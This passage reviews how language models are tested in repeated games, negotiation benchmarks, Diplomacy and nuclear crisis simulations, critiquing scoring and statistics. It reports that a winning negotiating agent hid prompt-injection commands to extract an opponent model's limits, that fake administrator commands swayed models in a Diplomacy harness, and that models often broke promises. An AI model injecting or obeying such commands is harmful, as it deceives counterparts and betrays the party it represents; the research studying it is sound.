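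After every pair had played, strategies gained or lost copies depending on their scores. A strategy with N copies went into the next phase with about N × (F/F̄)² copies, where F is its average score per move and F̄ is the average of F over all strategies. Each tournament had five phases. The models made nearly 32,000 decisions and gave written reasons for them.

The language models almost always survived. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors, and in one tournament Gemini eliminated all but one of its rivals. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous for them in hostile populations. Anthropic's Claude was the quickest to forgive, yet did better than OpenAI's model in direct competition.

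Survival is weak evidence of skill under these rules. A strategy that scored 25% below average in every phase would drop from two copies to 1.125, which rounds to one. In the next phase, one copy would become 0.56, which also rounds to one, so the strategy would survive unless the step that restored the population to its original size removed it. Growth is better evidence, but it depends on which opponents are left to exploit. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each model generation only once at each of the 10% and 25% ending probabilities, so the variation between runs is unknown.

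Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models were reasoning rather than recalling published results, because uncertain endings and unfamiliar opponents made memorised answers less useful. This argument seems only partly convincing, because the payoffs and most of the opponents are standard in a large literature that was probably in the models' training data. The models' written reasons do show attention to the opponent and the chance of another round, but one of the paper's examples also shows how such reasoning can go wrong.

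In that example, Gemini is playing Generous Tit for Tat, a version of Tit for Tat that cooperates after a defection 10% of the time. After three rounds, Gemini chooses to defect, citing the opponent's two defections and the 25% chance that the match ends after each round. But Generous Tit for Tat opens with cooperation and defects only in reply to a defection, so Gemini must have provoked both defections. If Gemini had also defected in round three, cooperating from then on would have scored about 9.3 points on average, compared with 5.6 for continuing to defect. The history Gemini was shown couldn't establish the opponent's strategy with certainty, but it did include Gemini's own moves.

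### Own payoff and joint payoff

A player can score highly in these games in ways that leave the other player worse off. Whether that counts as competence depends on what the player is supposed to achieve.

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five models play each other in 1,224 matches of ten rounds. The matches covered 144 two-player games in which each player had two possible actions. The models, all now old, were GPT-4, two earlier OpenAI models, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B. Each model's score was its total points divided by the most it could have earned if both players had acted entirely in its favour. GPT-4 came first with 0.854, just ahead of one of the earlier OpenAI models with 0.839, and Llama 2 came last with 0.697.

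GPT-4 scored 0.992 in games where both players want the same outcome, 0.871 in the Prisoner's Dilemma family and 0.798 in games where the players want to match but prefer different options. These scores don't fairly compare its skill across the three kinds of game, because the maximum assumes a partner who always does what suits GPT-4 best. In one of the matching games, each player gets 10 for matching on its preferred option and 7 for matching on the other, so two players who alternated perfectly between the options would each score only 0.85.

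In a closer study of the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 met an opponent that defected once, in the first round, and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. In this version, both players get 8 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 10 while the other gets nothing. Assuming that GPT-4 cooperates in the first round, the possible totals are:

| GPT-4's choice in rounds 2 to 10 | GPT-4's points | Opponent's points | Joint total |
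|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defects** | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| **Always cooperates** | 72 | 82 | 154 |

GPT-4's choice was the best one for a player who cares only about its own points, since this opponent never retaliated. It was a poor one for a mediator, or for a company that needs its partner to stay in business. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it started cooperating again.

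GPT-4 may not have defected for strategic reasons. In further experiments, it didn't change its behaviour in the last round or when the researchers varied the chance of another round, although both should matter to a player planning ahead. Its high score may come partly from a habit that happened to suit the game.

The wording of a prompt can also suggest a goal that the payoffs leave out. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) includes a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once and framed as an interaction between friends. GPT-4 cooperated, citing shared values and trust. Cooperating was a mistake according to the payoffs, but a person who valued the friendship might well do the same.

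A tester should therefore tell the model what to maximise and score it on that. If the model represents one party, the natural measure is its own payoff, and the rules should include any later losses from treating the other side badly. Joint payoff suits a mediator or a team, but it is harder to attribute to one player, because a model that cooperates with everyone will produce high totals with cooperative partners and be exploited by the rest. Testers can usefully report both payoffs, since a choice that lowers both is a mistake under either goal.

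GPT-4 made this kind of mistake in the matching game above, known as the Battle of the Sexes. Its opponent alternated between the two options, as people often do, but GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so they matched in only half of the rounds. GPT-4 earned 50 points and its opponent 35, when each could have had 85.

### Predicting the opponent and acting on the prediction

GPT-4 correctly predicted the other player's alternating moves from round five onwards when Akata and colleagues asked it to predict each next move. As an observer of the same match, it did so from round three. But it didn't act on its predictions until the researchers had it make one before each move. It then started taking turns from round five.

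The researchers then had 195 people play both games against GPT-4, with or without this extra step. With the step, people scored significantly higher in the Battle of the Sexes, and the two players chose the same option more often. People's scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma hardly changed, although mutual cooperation rose slightly.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) measured the gap between belief and action over many randomly generated games. It used three models whose internal workings can be inspected: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. Each model played against an opponent that chose between two actions with fixed probabilities. The model saw the payoffs and the history of play, and had to reply with a single letter.

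To find out what information a model had about its opponent, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model that estimates the opponent's probabilities from the language model's internal activations just before it answers. They also asked the model for its estimates, which were less accurate than the probe's. They then compared the model's expected payoff with that of a best response to each estimate.

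In about 95% of 1,000 games, a best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. This figure makes the model's play look worse than it was, because the researchers scored the probabilities that the model gave to both actions, so even a 2% chance of choosing the worse action counts as a loss. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's play covered only 34.4% of the distance from random choice to the best possible payoff, and acting on the probe's estimate would have provided 96.2% of the remaining improvement. The conclusion also held when the researchers counted only each model's most probable action.

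The models also fell short of the best response to their own stated estimates. That comparison doesn't involve the probe, so it holds even if the information the probe found isn't a belief the model uses. A bias towards particular letters explains part of the shortfall. Llama often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B. Switching the labels showed that the bias followed the letter, not the position in the list.

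Adding the probe's estimate to the prompt reduced this bias but didn't reliably raise payoffs. So although asking GPT-4 for a prediction first worked in one game against one simple opponent, it may not work in other games.

The gap is smaller in a newer model, GPT-5.4 mini. A best response to its own stated belief would have raised its payoff in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason in writing before they answered, formed more accurate beliefs and showed little of the letter bias. Sobotka and colleagues didn't report the same payoff comparison for those two models, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains in models that reason first.

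The models' beliefs also became less reliable as a game went on. Suppose an opponent is one of two types, which play A with probabilities 0.28 and 0.63. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds that it is the second type should be multiplied by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25. The researchers compared the changes in each model's beliefs with the correct changes, calculated in this way. For beliefs estimated by the probe, the correlation between the two fell to less than half its initial value by round ten, and the changes in belief became too small.

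Sobotka and colleagues also rewrote the games as a business problem, using wording from Lorè and Heydari. The model played a chief executive meeting a counterpart from another firm, and each had to choose a strategy without knowing the other's choice. The probe's estimates remained more accurate than the stated ones, and beliefs still became less reliable over time. The smaller models were noticeably worse at working out the opponent's strategy in this version.

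Sobotka and colleagues found gaps in forming beliefs and in acting on them, and they conclude that the abstract presentation of the games causes neither. Their evidence supports this only for forming beliefs, because they didn't repeat the payoff comparison with the business wording. The chief executive in the business wording also had a complete payoff table, which real executives don't have.

Good play doesn't prove that a model has an accurate belief about its opponent either. In one version of the experiment, Llama chose the best response to the opponent's true type 94% of the time, even though the probe had more trouble identifying the type in that version than in any other. Llama may have responded to the opponent's past moves without inferring its type.

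A model can also correctly describe how often an opponent plays each move and still miss the rule behind those choices. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, an opponent who always copies your last move will play each option a third of the time if you do. A player who looked only at these frequencies would think the opponent was choosing at random and expect to break even, but a player who knew the rule could win every round after the first.

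Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, tested whether language models can identify a player's strategy from its moves. They showed seven model configurations between 100 and 1,000 rounds of Rock-Paper-Scissors, along with a list of possible strategies, and asked which one each player was using. Some strategies chose moves with fixed probabilities, and others reacted to the previous round. A standard statistical method, which picks the strategy that makes the observed moves most probable, was right every time. The language models made mistakes, and longer histories generally didn't help and often made them less accurate.

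In a second experiment, four of these configurations had to continue the game as the players they had identified. The researchers also gave each model the true history at every step and asked only for the next move, to separate a failure to apply the rule from errors that build up over a long continuation. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Correct next moves | Cases where the model had named the right strategy | All cases |
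|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek Reasoner** | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| **GPT-5** | 89.5% | 82.5% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 70.0% | 54.2% |
| **DeepSeek Chat** | 66.7% | 52.5% |

Even after naming the right strategy, the two weaker configurations got about three moves in ten wrong. Comparing overall move frequencies would often miss a wrong strategy. In 41.8% of the 282 cases where a model had recovered the wrong strategy, its moves still had almost the same frequencies as the true player's.

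Rules that depended on the last two rounds were harder still. DeepSeek Reasoner, the best of the four, usually recognised them but followed them less consistently. In a related task with a single sequence of letters, most models did much worse when each letter depended on the previous eight, and telling them the rule didn't consistently fix this.

Wang and colleagues asked the models to imitate players, not to beat them, so their study doesn't show how many points a model would lose through these errors. A model could sometimes win without knowing the full rule. But if an opponent's moves depend on what happened several rounds ago, a model that names the right strategy may still fail to predict the next move, and it needs that prediction to choose the best response.

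## Testing negotiation in bargaining games and Diplomacy

A tester can rarely calculate the best next offer in a negotiation, because the players talk freely and hide what a deal is worth to them. The tester can still use the rules to score the deal the players reach, but has to decide which feature of the deal to count.

### Scoring the same sales in four ways

In the earlier van example, the van is worth €6,000 to the seller because a dealer has offered her that much. This is her walk-away value, or what she gets if the negotiation fails. The van is worth €10,000 to the buyer because he can find an equally good one elsewhere for that price, so he won't pay more. Both figures are private values because each side knows only its own.

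A second issue can increase the surplus. The seller also owns a roof rack worth €500 to her and €1,500 to the buyer, so including it in the sale adds €1,000 to the €4,000 surplus, whatever the price. To discover this, the two have to talk about what they want, but sharing that information can weaken their positions on price.

Suppose two models each try to sell a hundred vans. Model A discusses only the price, settles at €7,500 and closes 90% of its sales. Model B includes the roof rack, settles at €8,100 and closes 80%.

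| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Rate of agreement** | 90% | 80% |
| **Seller's gain per completed sale** | €1,500 | €1,600 |
| **Seller's gain per negotiation** | €1,350 | €1,280 |
| **Joint gain per negotiation** | €3,600 | €4,000 |

Model A is the better agent for the seller because the seller gains more from it on average. Model B creates more value for the two sides together. Model B would also seem better for the seller if the tester excluded failed negotiations, but a seller's actual results include them.

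The rate of agreement is the least informative of the four measures. Negotiations should end without a deal when no price suits both sides, and a model could reach 100% by accepting every offer, including €5,000 for a van that the dealer would buy for €6,000.

### GLEE's two-player games

*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark made up of three kinds of two-player game. In its price negotiations, a seller and a buyer take turns naming a price, and each player's gain is its share of the surplus, as in the van sale. The benchmark also measures efficiency, which is 1 if the product sells at a price that suits both sides. Ending without a sale also scores 1 if the seller values the product at least as much as the buyer does. Every other outcome scores 0.

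In the bargaining games, two players divide a sum of money, and each round of delay shrinks what they will receive. The economist Ariel Rubinstein solved a version of this game with no deadline in 1982. If a round's delay multiplies the first player's payoff by δ₁ and the second player's by δ₂, and both players know this, the first player's equilibrium share is

p* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

and the second player accepts at once. If delay costs the first player 10% a round and the second player 20%, the first player should get 0.2/0.28, or about 71%. The more patient player has the stronger position.

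GLEE measures the fairness of a division as 1 − 4(p − ½)², where p is the first player's share. An equal split scores 1, and the equilibrium split above scores 0.82. Failing to agree also scores 1, because both players get nothing. A high fairness score can therefore come from generosity, weak bargaining or no deal.

In the third kind of game, a seller tries to persuade a buyer. Each round, the seller knows whether a product is good or bad and sends the buyer a message. The price is 1, a bad product is worth nothing, and the seller earns 1 from any sale. Suppose that half of the products are good and that a good one is worth 1.25 to the buyer. Without further information, a product is worth 0.625 on average, so the buyer shouldn't buy. A seller who could commit to a policy in advance would do best to recommend every good product and a quarter of the bad ones. Then 80% of recommended products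 would be good, and a recommended product would be worth 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 on average, just enough for the buyer to accept. The seller would make a sale in 62.5% of rounds, compared with 50% for an honest seller. A seller's high score may therefore partly reflect skilful lying.

Shapira and colleagues created 1,320 versions of the games by varying the values, the number of rounds, what the players knew about each other and whether they could write free text. Thirteen models from 2024 and 2025 played about 80,000 games against each other, and 3,405 people played against models. Because no model played every version equally often, the researchers used regressions to separate the effect of the player from the effect of the game. The table shows the estimated effect on a player's own gain, relative to Gemini 1.5 Flash in the same role.

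| | People | Range across the 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| **Bargaining, makes the first offer** | +6.6 | −6.9 to +1.4 |
| **Bargaining, receives the first offer** | −17.1 | −1.5 to +2.6 |
| **Price negotiation, seller** | −26.6 | 0 to +4.0 |
| **Price negotiation, buyer** | −14.5 | 0 to +5.3 |
| **Persuasion, seller** | +20.5 | −0.1 to +6.3 |
| **Persuasion, buyer** | +54.8 | 0 to +28.3 |

People did either better or worse than every model in each role, so these results can't support a general claim that models negotiate better or worse than people. (The records of human play also allow researchers to compare base models with preference-tuned ones.)

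Shapira and colleagues suggest that anchoring explains the human results in bargaining, meaning that people let the first offer shape their idea of a reasonable deal. When a model made the first offer to a person, the offer's correlation with the model's final payoff was 0.63. The correlation was only 0.18 when a person made the first offer to a model. This difference fits anchoring, but it would also appear if people accepted more first offers than models did, perhaps to finish sooner.

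A model's rank also depended on its role and its opponent. In bargaining, OpenAI's o3-mini ranked last of the 13 models when it made the first offer but third when it received the first offer. Mistral Large did poorly overall as the first player, yet it was the best choice against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which generally did best as the second player. For someone who knows which model the other side uses, results against that model are more useful than an overall ranking.

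In the benchmark, letting players write free text raised efficiency in bargaining by about one or two percentage points. In the persuasion games, where efficiency is the share of good products that the buyer bought, free text lowered it by 9 to 19 points compared with a plain recommendation. Shapira and colleagues suspect that free text adds noise when buyers could otherwise judge a seller by its record.

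### Agreement among six parties

Many negotiations involve more than two parties, some of which may be able to block a deal. In 2024, Abdelnabi and colleagues published a benchmark based on scoreable games, a format that teachers use to train negotiators. Six parties discuss five issues connected with a construction project, such as how tall to build a tower. Each party has a secret table for scoring deals out of 100, and a minimum score for a deal to be acceptable. After 24 rounds of proposals, the party leading the project makes a final proposal, which succeeds if it is acceptable to at least five parties, including the two that hold a veto.

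The basic game has 720 possible deals, of which 55 would succeed and 12 would satisfy all six parties. The same model usually plays every party, so the success rate measures how well copies of a model reach agreement with each other, not how well the model would represent one party against a determined opponent.

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the experiments with more models, playing each game 20 times. Two smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 95% and 90% of runs of the basic game, compared with 81% for GPT-4 in the original study, so scores on this game are now close to the maximum. The same two models satisfied all six parties in only 55% and 65% of runs, which leaves more room for improvement.

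Success in the basic game was a poor guide to success in the benchmark's other games:

| Successful final deals | GPT-4 (original study) | GPT-4o mini | Mistral-Small | Qwen2.5-72B | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Basic game** | 81% | 55% | 80% | 85% | 63% |
| **Game 1** | 65% | 35% | 25% | 80% | 79% |
| **Game 2** | 70% | 15% | 40% | 30% | 68% |
| **Game 3** | 86% | 55% | 0% | 80% | 83% |

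With only 20 runs, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so some of the differences may be chance. But chance can't plausibly explain why Mistral-Small succeeded 80% of the time in the basic game and never in Game 3. Mistral-Small did better than GPT-4o mini in two of the four games and worse in the other two.

The last column comes from a program that doesn't use language. Each party in turn takes an earlier proposal and goes through the issues in random order, changing each in its own favor until the deal reaches its threshold. In every game, this rule satisfied all six parties more often than any of the four models in the table did. It would be easy to exploit, because it uses no information about what the other parties want or whether they are bluffing. Its success suggests that a model can do well in these games without much skill in persuasion or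 in reading other parties, so even an 80% success rate may not be good evidence of either skill.

Results also depended on the prompt. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tried all 16 combinations of four prompt components, such as an instruction to think about the other parties' preferences. GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%, while Qwen2.5-72B's stayed between 80% and 95%. Qwen did better with every prompt, but its lead varied from 20 to 85 percentage points.

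The success rate also doesn't show which parties made concessions to reach the agreement. When the researchers told one party without a veto to be greedy, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 55% to 80%, and the greedy party kept a higher score for itself. When they told all six parties to be greedy, Qwen's rate fell from 85% to 15%. To test how well a model represents a client, a tester would need to report that client's score and have other models play the remaining parties.

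Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found that the games were less varied than they appeared. All five games supplied with the benchmark were about construction projects, and so were all ten new games that the researchers generated with its prompt. When they removed words such as "project" and "resources" from the prompt, they got games about other subjects, including a military budget and a conference.

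### A competition between prompts

The results above compare models, while *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) compares prompts on a single model, GPT-4o mini. Its 253 participants, recruited from more than 50 countries, wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents then held about 120,000 negotiations with each other over a chair sale, a lease or a job offer. The chair sale involved only price, but the lease and job offer involved several issues, so the agents could create value by trading concessions.

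The competition scored the value an agent claimed for itself, the total value created, the number of turns needed and the other agent's rating of the negotiation. That rating can show whether the other side would choose to negotiate again. Agents' ratings correlated at 0.54 with those from people who negotiated against the same agents.

Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each prompt for how much it emphasised warmth. In the lease and job negotiations, agents with warmer prompts earned more for themselves and created more value, because they reached agreement more often. Among completed deals, however, they earned less than colder agents. Agents with more dominant prompts earned more from completed deals in these negotiations but created less value.

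This is the same choice that separated Model A from Model B in the van example. Looking only at completed deals may also understate how well warm agents do. If warmth rescues negotiations that would otherwise have failed, the additional deals may be the ones with the least to gain. The competition also isn't evidence that warmth itself caused the better results, because participants chose what to write, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have given better advice on other matters.

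The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection. It hid commands in its messages that made the opposing model reveal what it would accept, then pressured that model whenever an offer was worse than the revealed figure. Other agents' ratings put it in the bottom 4% for the impression it left. Its payoff was valid under the rules but depended on an opponent that obeys instructions from the other side. A person would not obey such a command, and a better-protected model might not either.

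Following its prompt, the best overall agent privately worked out its aims, the value of each issue, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before it spoke. It reached agreement in 81% of negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, the 93rd for claiming it and the 97th for the impression it left on the other agent. Agents built on the same model could therefore finish near the top or the bottom depending on their prompts. A comparison between two models that uses only one prompt may mainly show which model the prompt suits.

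### Diplomacy and its scoring

Diplomacy adds alliances and a map to these problems. The board has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. A player can keep one army or fleet for each centre it controls, and wins by controlling 18. On each turn, a unit can hold, move, support another unit or, if it is a fleet at sea, carry an army across water. All units are equally strong, so an attacker needs support to dislodge even an unsupported defender.

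That support can come from another player, which gives players a reason to negotiate. For example, England can promise to support a German move into Sweden. But the rules don't enforce promises, and Germany must submit its orders before it sees whether England has kept this one.

Nobody can calculate an exact best response in Diplomacy, because a player with many units can have more than 10⁶⁴ possible combinations of orders in a single turn. Testers therefore rely on results against particular opponents and need a way to score those results.

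In *DipLLM*, Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a language model for no-press Diplomacy and tested it in games where one agent plays one power and copies of another agent play the other six. A player's score is the square of its final number of supply centres, divided by the sum of the squares for all seven players. Seven equally good players would each average 1/7, or about 14.3%. Squaring rewards a player for dominating the board. A player that finishes with 10 centres while the others have 4 each controls 29% of the centres but scores 100/196, or 51%.

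DipLLM, which is based on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, scored 23.0% against a mixed group of agents. Cicero scored 20.8%, but without search, the step in which it normally looks ahead before choosing its orders. DipLLM also won more than one game in seven (14.3%) against six copies of Cicero that did use search. One copy of Cicero might do just as well against six copies of DipLLM, since an unusual player in a seven-player game may do well simply because the others play as if their opponents were like themselves. A tester should therefore run the match both ways.

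General-purpose models did much worse at the same game. In a group with three of them, DipLLM scored 60.7%, compared with 16.3% for o3-mini, 14.6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.7% for GPT-4o. None of the three had received DipLLM's training, which used a search program to estimate the value of possible orders.

The harness also made a large difference. Before that training, the underlying Llama model scored 0.2% against six copies of an older program, DipNet, when it wrote all of its orders at once. It scored 9.9% when the harness had it write one unit's order at a time, with the orders it had already chosen included in the prompt. Training then raised this to 29.4%. Xu and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, using the game's rewards instead of human raters to rank orders. That version scored only 1.2%. They attribute this to the difficulty of judging which of two complicated sets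 of orders is better.

### What earned Cicero's victories

None of the DipLLM results involve negotiation. Cicero attracted attention in 2022 because it could negotiate with people in ordinary English. It scored more than twice the human average in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of players with several games. Some news reports cited these results as evidence that it had mastered negotiation.

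Cicero's score doesn't show whether its messages helped it win, because a planning component chooses its moves and a language model writes messages to fit them. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports an attempt to separate the two effects, using 180 games in which Cicero played every power. In each game, only three of the seven copies could send messages. They sent either Cicero's usual messages, only those about moves, or random messages from old games.

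The best of these options, sending only messages about moves, added an estimated 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9), so the true effect could be zero or nearly a whole centre. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. A tester who didn't balance the powers between players could easily mistake a favourable starting position for skill.

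Copies of Cicero may pay little attention to messages, so the researchers also measured persuasion in 24 games against people, most of which Cicero won. Each player recorded its planned orders before the discussion began. An attempt at persuasion counted as successful if another player then ordered a suggested move that it hadn't planned. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, compared with 10.9% for Cicero's attempts to persuade people.

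This difference may partly reflect distrust. The players knew there was a bot in the game and became good at identifying it. They suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. However, a program that looked for broken commitments flagged Cicero less often than it flagged people, though only about half of the messages it flagged really were broken commitments. Cicero's messages might have been more persuasive coming from a person.

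Both sets of results suggest that Cicero won mainly because it chose good moves. They also fit the finding that Cicero didn't help the people it advised when it suggested only messages.

### A Diplomacy test for any model

Cicero and DipLLM both needed training on Diplomacy. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built a harness that lets ordinary language models play without that training. The harness describes the board in words, lists every legal order and passes messages between the players. If a model gives an invalid order, the harness prompts it again, and if the orders are still invalid after repeated attempts, the unit holds its position.

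Each tested model played France in 20 full-press games, with three rounds of messages before each set of moves. A small open model, Devstral-Small, played the other six powers. Keeping the country and the opponents the same makes the comparison fairer, but it also limits the results to one starting position and one rather weak kind of opponent. The games ended in 1925 at the latest, and the researchers scored them as follows:

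game score = years survived + supply centres + years left after a win

The published scores are consistent with counting years from 1900, so a model that survived to 1925 with 16 centres would score 25 + 16 = 41. One that won in 1920 with 18 centres would score 25 + 18 + 5 = 48.

OpenAI's o3 had the highest average in the published table, at 41.2 ± 3.1, followed by Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 at 40.6 ± 3.7. Google's small Gemma 3 model had the lowest, at 29.4 ± 1.0. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the ranking is mainly useful for judging the method. Scores had a correlation of 0.65 with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. This suggests that the two tests measure something in common, which could equally be strategic skill or a general ability such as following a long prompt.

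Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, so some of what the score counts as bad strategy is a failure to write a legal order. Prompts had a large effect here too. The main comparison used a plain prompt, but Duffy and colleagues also wrote one that strongly discouraged holding and gave examples of support orders. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine games out of ten with that prompt and three with the plain one.

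Testing one model cost between $15 and $250. To study particular moments more cheaply, the researchers replayed a single turn many times. In one experiment, a model playing Turkey had to win over six hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small. Lies improved relations in 11% of attempts, and fake commands from an administrator did so in 31%. The winning bargainer in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition exploited the same weakness. Success at persuading these opponents may reflect their gullibility more than the persuader's skill.

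The harness also lets researchers compare what models promise with what they do. In eight games for each of four models, GPT-4o identified France's promises and checked them against France's next orders. The models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises on average. They broke promises to support another unit more often, between 66% and 76% of the time. Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as strategic, since keeping such a promise ties up a unit. But they also report that support orders were often invalid, so some apparent betrayals may have been failed attempts to help.

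### Playing with and without messages

A full-press score depends on both the quality of a model's moves and the effect of its messages. To separate them, a tester can run the same game without messages. If model A leads model B by a similar amount in both versions, the lead probably comes from A's moves. If the lead grows when the players can talk, A may be the better negotiator. If it shrinks, talking may have helped B more or hurt A's play.

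Duffy and colleagues tried this with o3 and Kimi-K2:

| | o3's lead over Kimi-K2 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| **Without messages (no-press)** | 3.1 | 0.021 |
| **With messages (full-press)** | 0.65 | 0.79 |

o3 was clearly ahead of Kimi-K2, by roughly the value of three supply centres, when the players could not exchange messages, but the two were almost level in the full-press games, where they could. In those games, the other powers also regarded o3 more favourably than Kimi-K2, even though o3 usually built up a large army. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relations held o3 back because it became reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, a model can be good at winning goodwill and still gain little from it under this scoring.

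The results support the claim that o3 had a lead in games without messages, but they are much weaker evidence that messages reduced that lead. Only the lead without messages has a p-value below 0.05, which doesn't establish that the two leads differ. The lead was 3.1 without messages and 0.65 with them, a change of −2.45. The standard errors implied by the p-values are about 1.3 and 2.4, respectively, which gives the change a standard error of about 2.8. A change of this size could easily be due to chance.

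A tester would need about 200 games for each model in each version, ten times the number in the benchmark, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real change of 2.45. For o3, the full-press games alone would cost around $2,500 at the prices Duffy and colleagues paid. A large laboratory could afford that, but many other researchers might not be able to. Replaying selected turns would be cheaper, but it would miss promises that help or hurt a player several turns later.

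Even with enough games, turning off all messages does not isolate the effect of the tested model's negotiation, because its opponents can't negotiate with each other either and may find it harder to unite against a leader. Players can also still communicate through their orders. A player can propose an alliance by supporting another player's unit without being asked, and even an impossible order can serve as a signal.

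It is therefore better to change only the tested model's messages and leave everyone else free to talk. The tester can silence that one player, or replace its messages with random ones, as in the Cicero experiment. The tester can also use the same model to choose the moves in every game and vary which model writes the messages. Any difference in score would then come from the messages and the other players' responses to them. This is easy with a system like Cicero, which already separates choosing moves from writing messages. With an ordinary language model, the harness would have to get the moves first and then pass them to the model that writes the messages. It would also have to let the first model revise its moves after reading the replies, because a negotiator that can't change its plans has little to offer the other players.

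## Testing decisions in crisis simulations and wargames

A player wins Diplomacy by controlling 18 supply centres. Real crises have no such rule, so the designer of a crisis simulation has to decide what counts as winning.

### How a designer builds a crisis

The designer first gives each player a state or leader to play, and describes its forces, aims and view of the other side. The designer then lists the actions players may take, from a diplomatic protest to a nuclear strike. A fixed list makes choices easy to count, but it rules out anything the designer didn't think of.

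The turn order determines what players know when they choose. Players who move at the same time have to predict each other's moves, while a player who moves second can react to the first. Adjudication determines what the players' actions lead to. Human umpires often do this in wargames for people, while tests of models use a formula or another model. The victory rule determines when the game ends and who has won.

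When an umpire or a model decides whether a player's naval patrol deters the enemy, the player's result depends partly on that judgement. Such a test is therefore partly rater-judged, even if it ends with a winner and a loser.

A formula also involves judgement. Suppose two states each choose conventional or nuclear force at the same time. The state that uses more force takes 3 points of territory from the other, and equal force changes nothing. The table shows the row state's payoff.

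| | Other state stays conventional | Other state goes nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay conventional** | 0 | −3 |
| **Go nuclear** | +3 | 0 |

Going nuclear is the best response to either choice, so a model that refuses to do it will lose to one that does. Suppose the designer also takes c points from both states whenever either goes nuclear. Against a conventional opponent, going nuclear then earns 3 − c instead of 0, so restraint is better if c is above 3. Against a nuclear opponent, going nuclear earns −c and restraint earns −3 − c, so going nuclear is still better. With c above 3, there are therefore two equilibria, one in which both states stay conventional and one in which both go nuclear. A model that meets restraint with restraint is making a mistake if the designer sets c to 0, but playing well if the designer sets it to 10.

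### Winning, escalating and resembling an expert

Researchers have measured models' behaviour in simulated crises in three ways. They can measure success by the payoff a model earns under the victory rule. They can measure escalation by scoring how forceful each available action is. They can also measure similarity to people by comparing the model's choices with those of human players or by asking experts whether its behaviour was plausible.

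A model that gives up an island to avoid a war would lose under a rule that counts territory, but it would get an excellent score for avoiding escalation. Its decision would resemble the experts' only if they would have given up the island too.

Of three possible measures, escalation scores, similarity to experts, and winning, only winning is a payoff. A model can get a low escalation score through wise restraint or by surrendering everything, and it can resemble experts by repeating their mistakes. Winning is closer to strategic competence because it depends on what the opponent does. But a win only shows that the model met the aims in the victory rule against a particular pool of opponents.

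### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Newer models have since replaced all three.

State Alpha has better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads. State Beta has 347 warheads but a much larger army. Alpha is always the aggressor, and the cause of the crisis depends on which of seven scenarios is used. Players choose from 30 actions, which Payne numbered from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres). All-out conventional war is 100, announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration is 125, and a limited nuclear strike is 450. Payne gave the models the descriptions of the actions but not the numbers.

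Each turn has three steps. The model assesses the situation and both sides' credibility, predicts the opponent's next action, and then chooses a signal (what it says it will do) and an action (what it does). The signal and action can differ, so a model can bluff. Both sides choose at the same time, and neither sees the other's signal until the next turn. A signal therefore comes too late to warn the opponent and can only affect how much the opponent trusts later signals.

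According to the appendices, the state that took the higher action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A state wins outright if it leads by 5 points. If neither does, the state that is ahead when time runs out wins. A player can also surrender. If both players choose 1,000 on the same turn, the game ends in mutual destruction. Nuclear combat wears down both sides' forces, but deaths don't affect the score.

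This is close to the game above with c set to zero. The rules also give players a reason to use nuclear weapons early, because a threat to destroy cities, numbered 850 or 950, counts as only 350 until someone has crossed the 450 threshold.

The rule may also explain two of Payne's more striking findings. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list, perhaps because the models could see the territory balance and a concession loses territory to any opponent that does more. Payne calls this finding puzzling and somewhat alarming. Opponents also backed down after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions. This may be because backing down usually loses territory under the rule, though Payne takes it as evidence that nuclear threats rarely deter.

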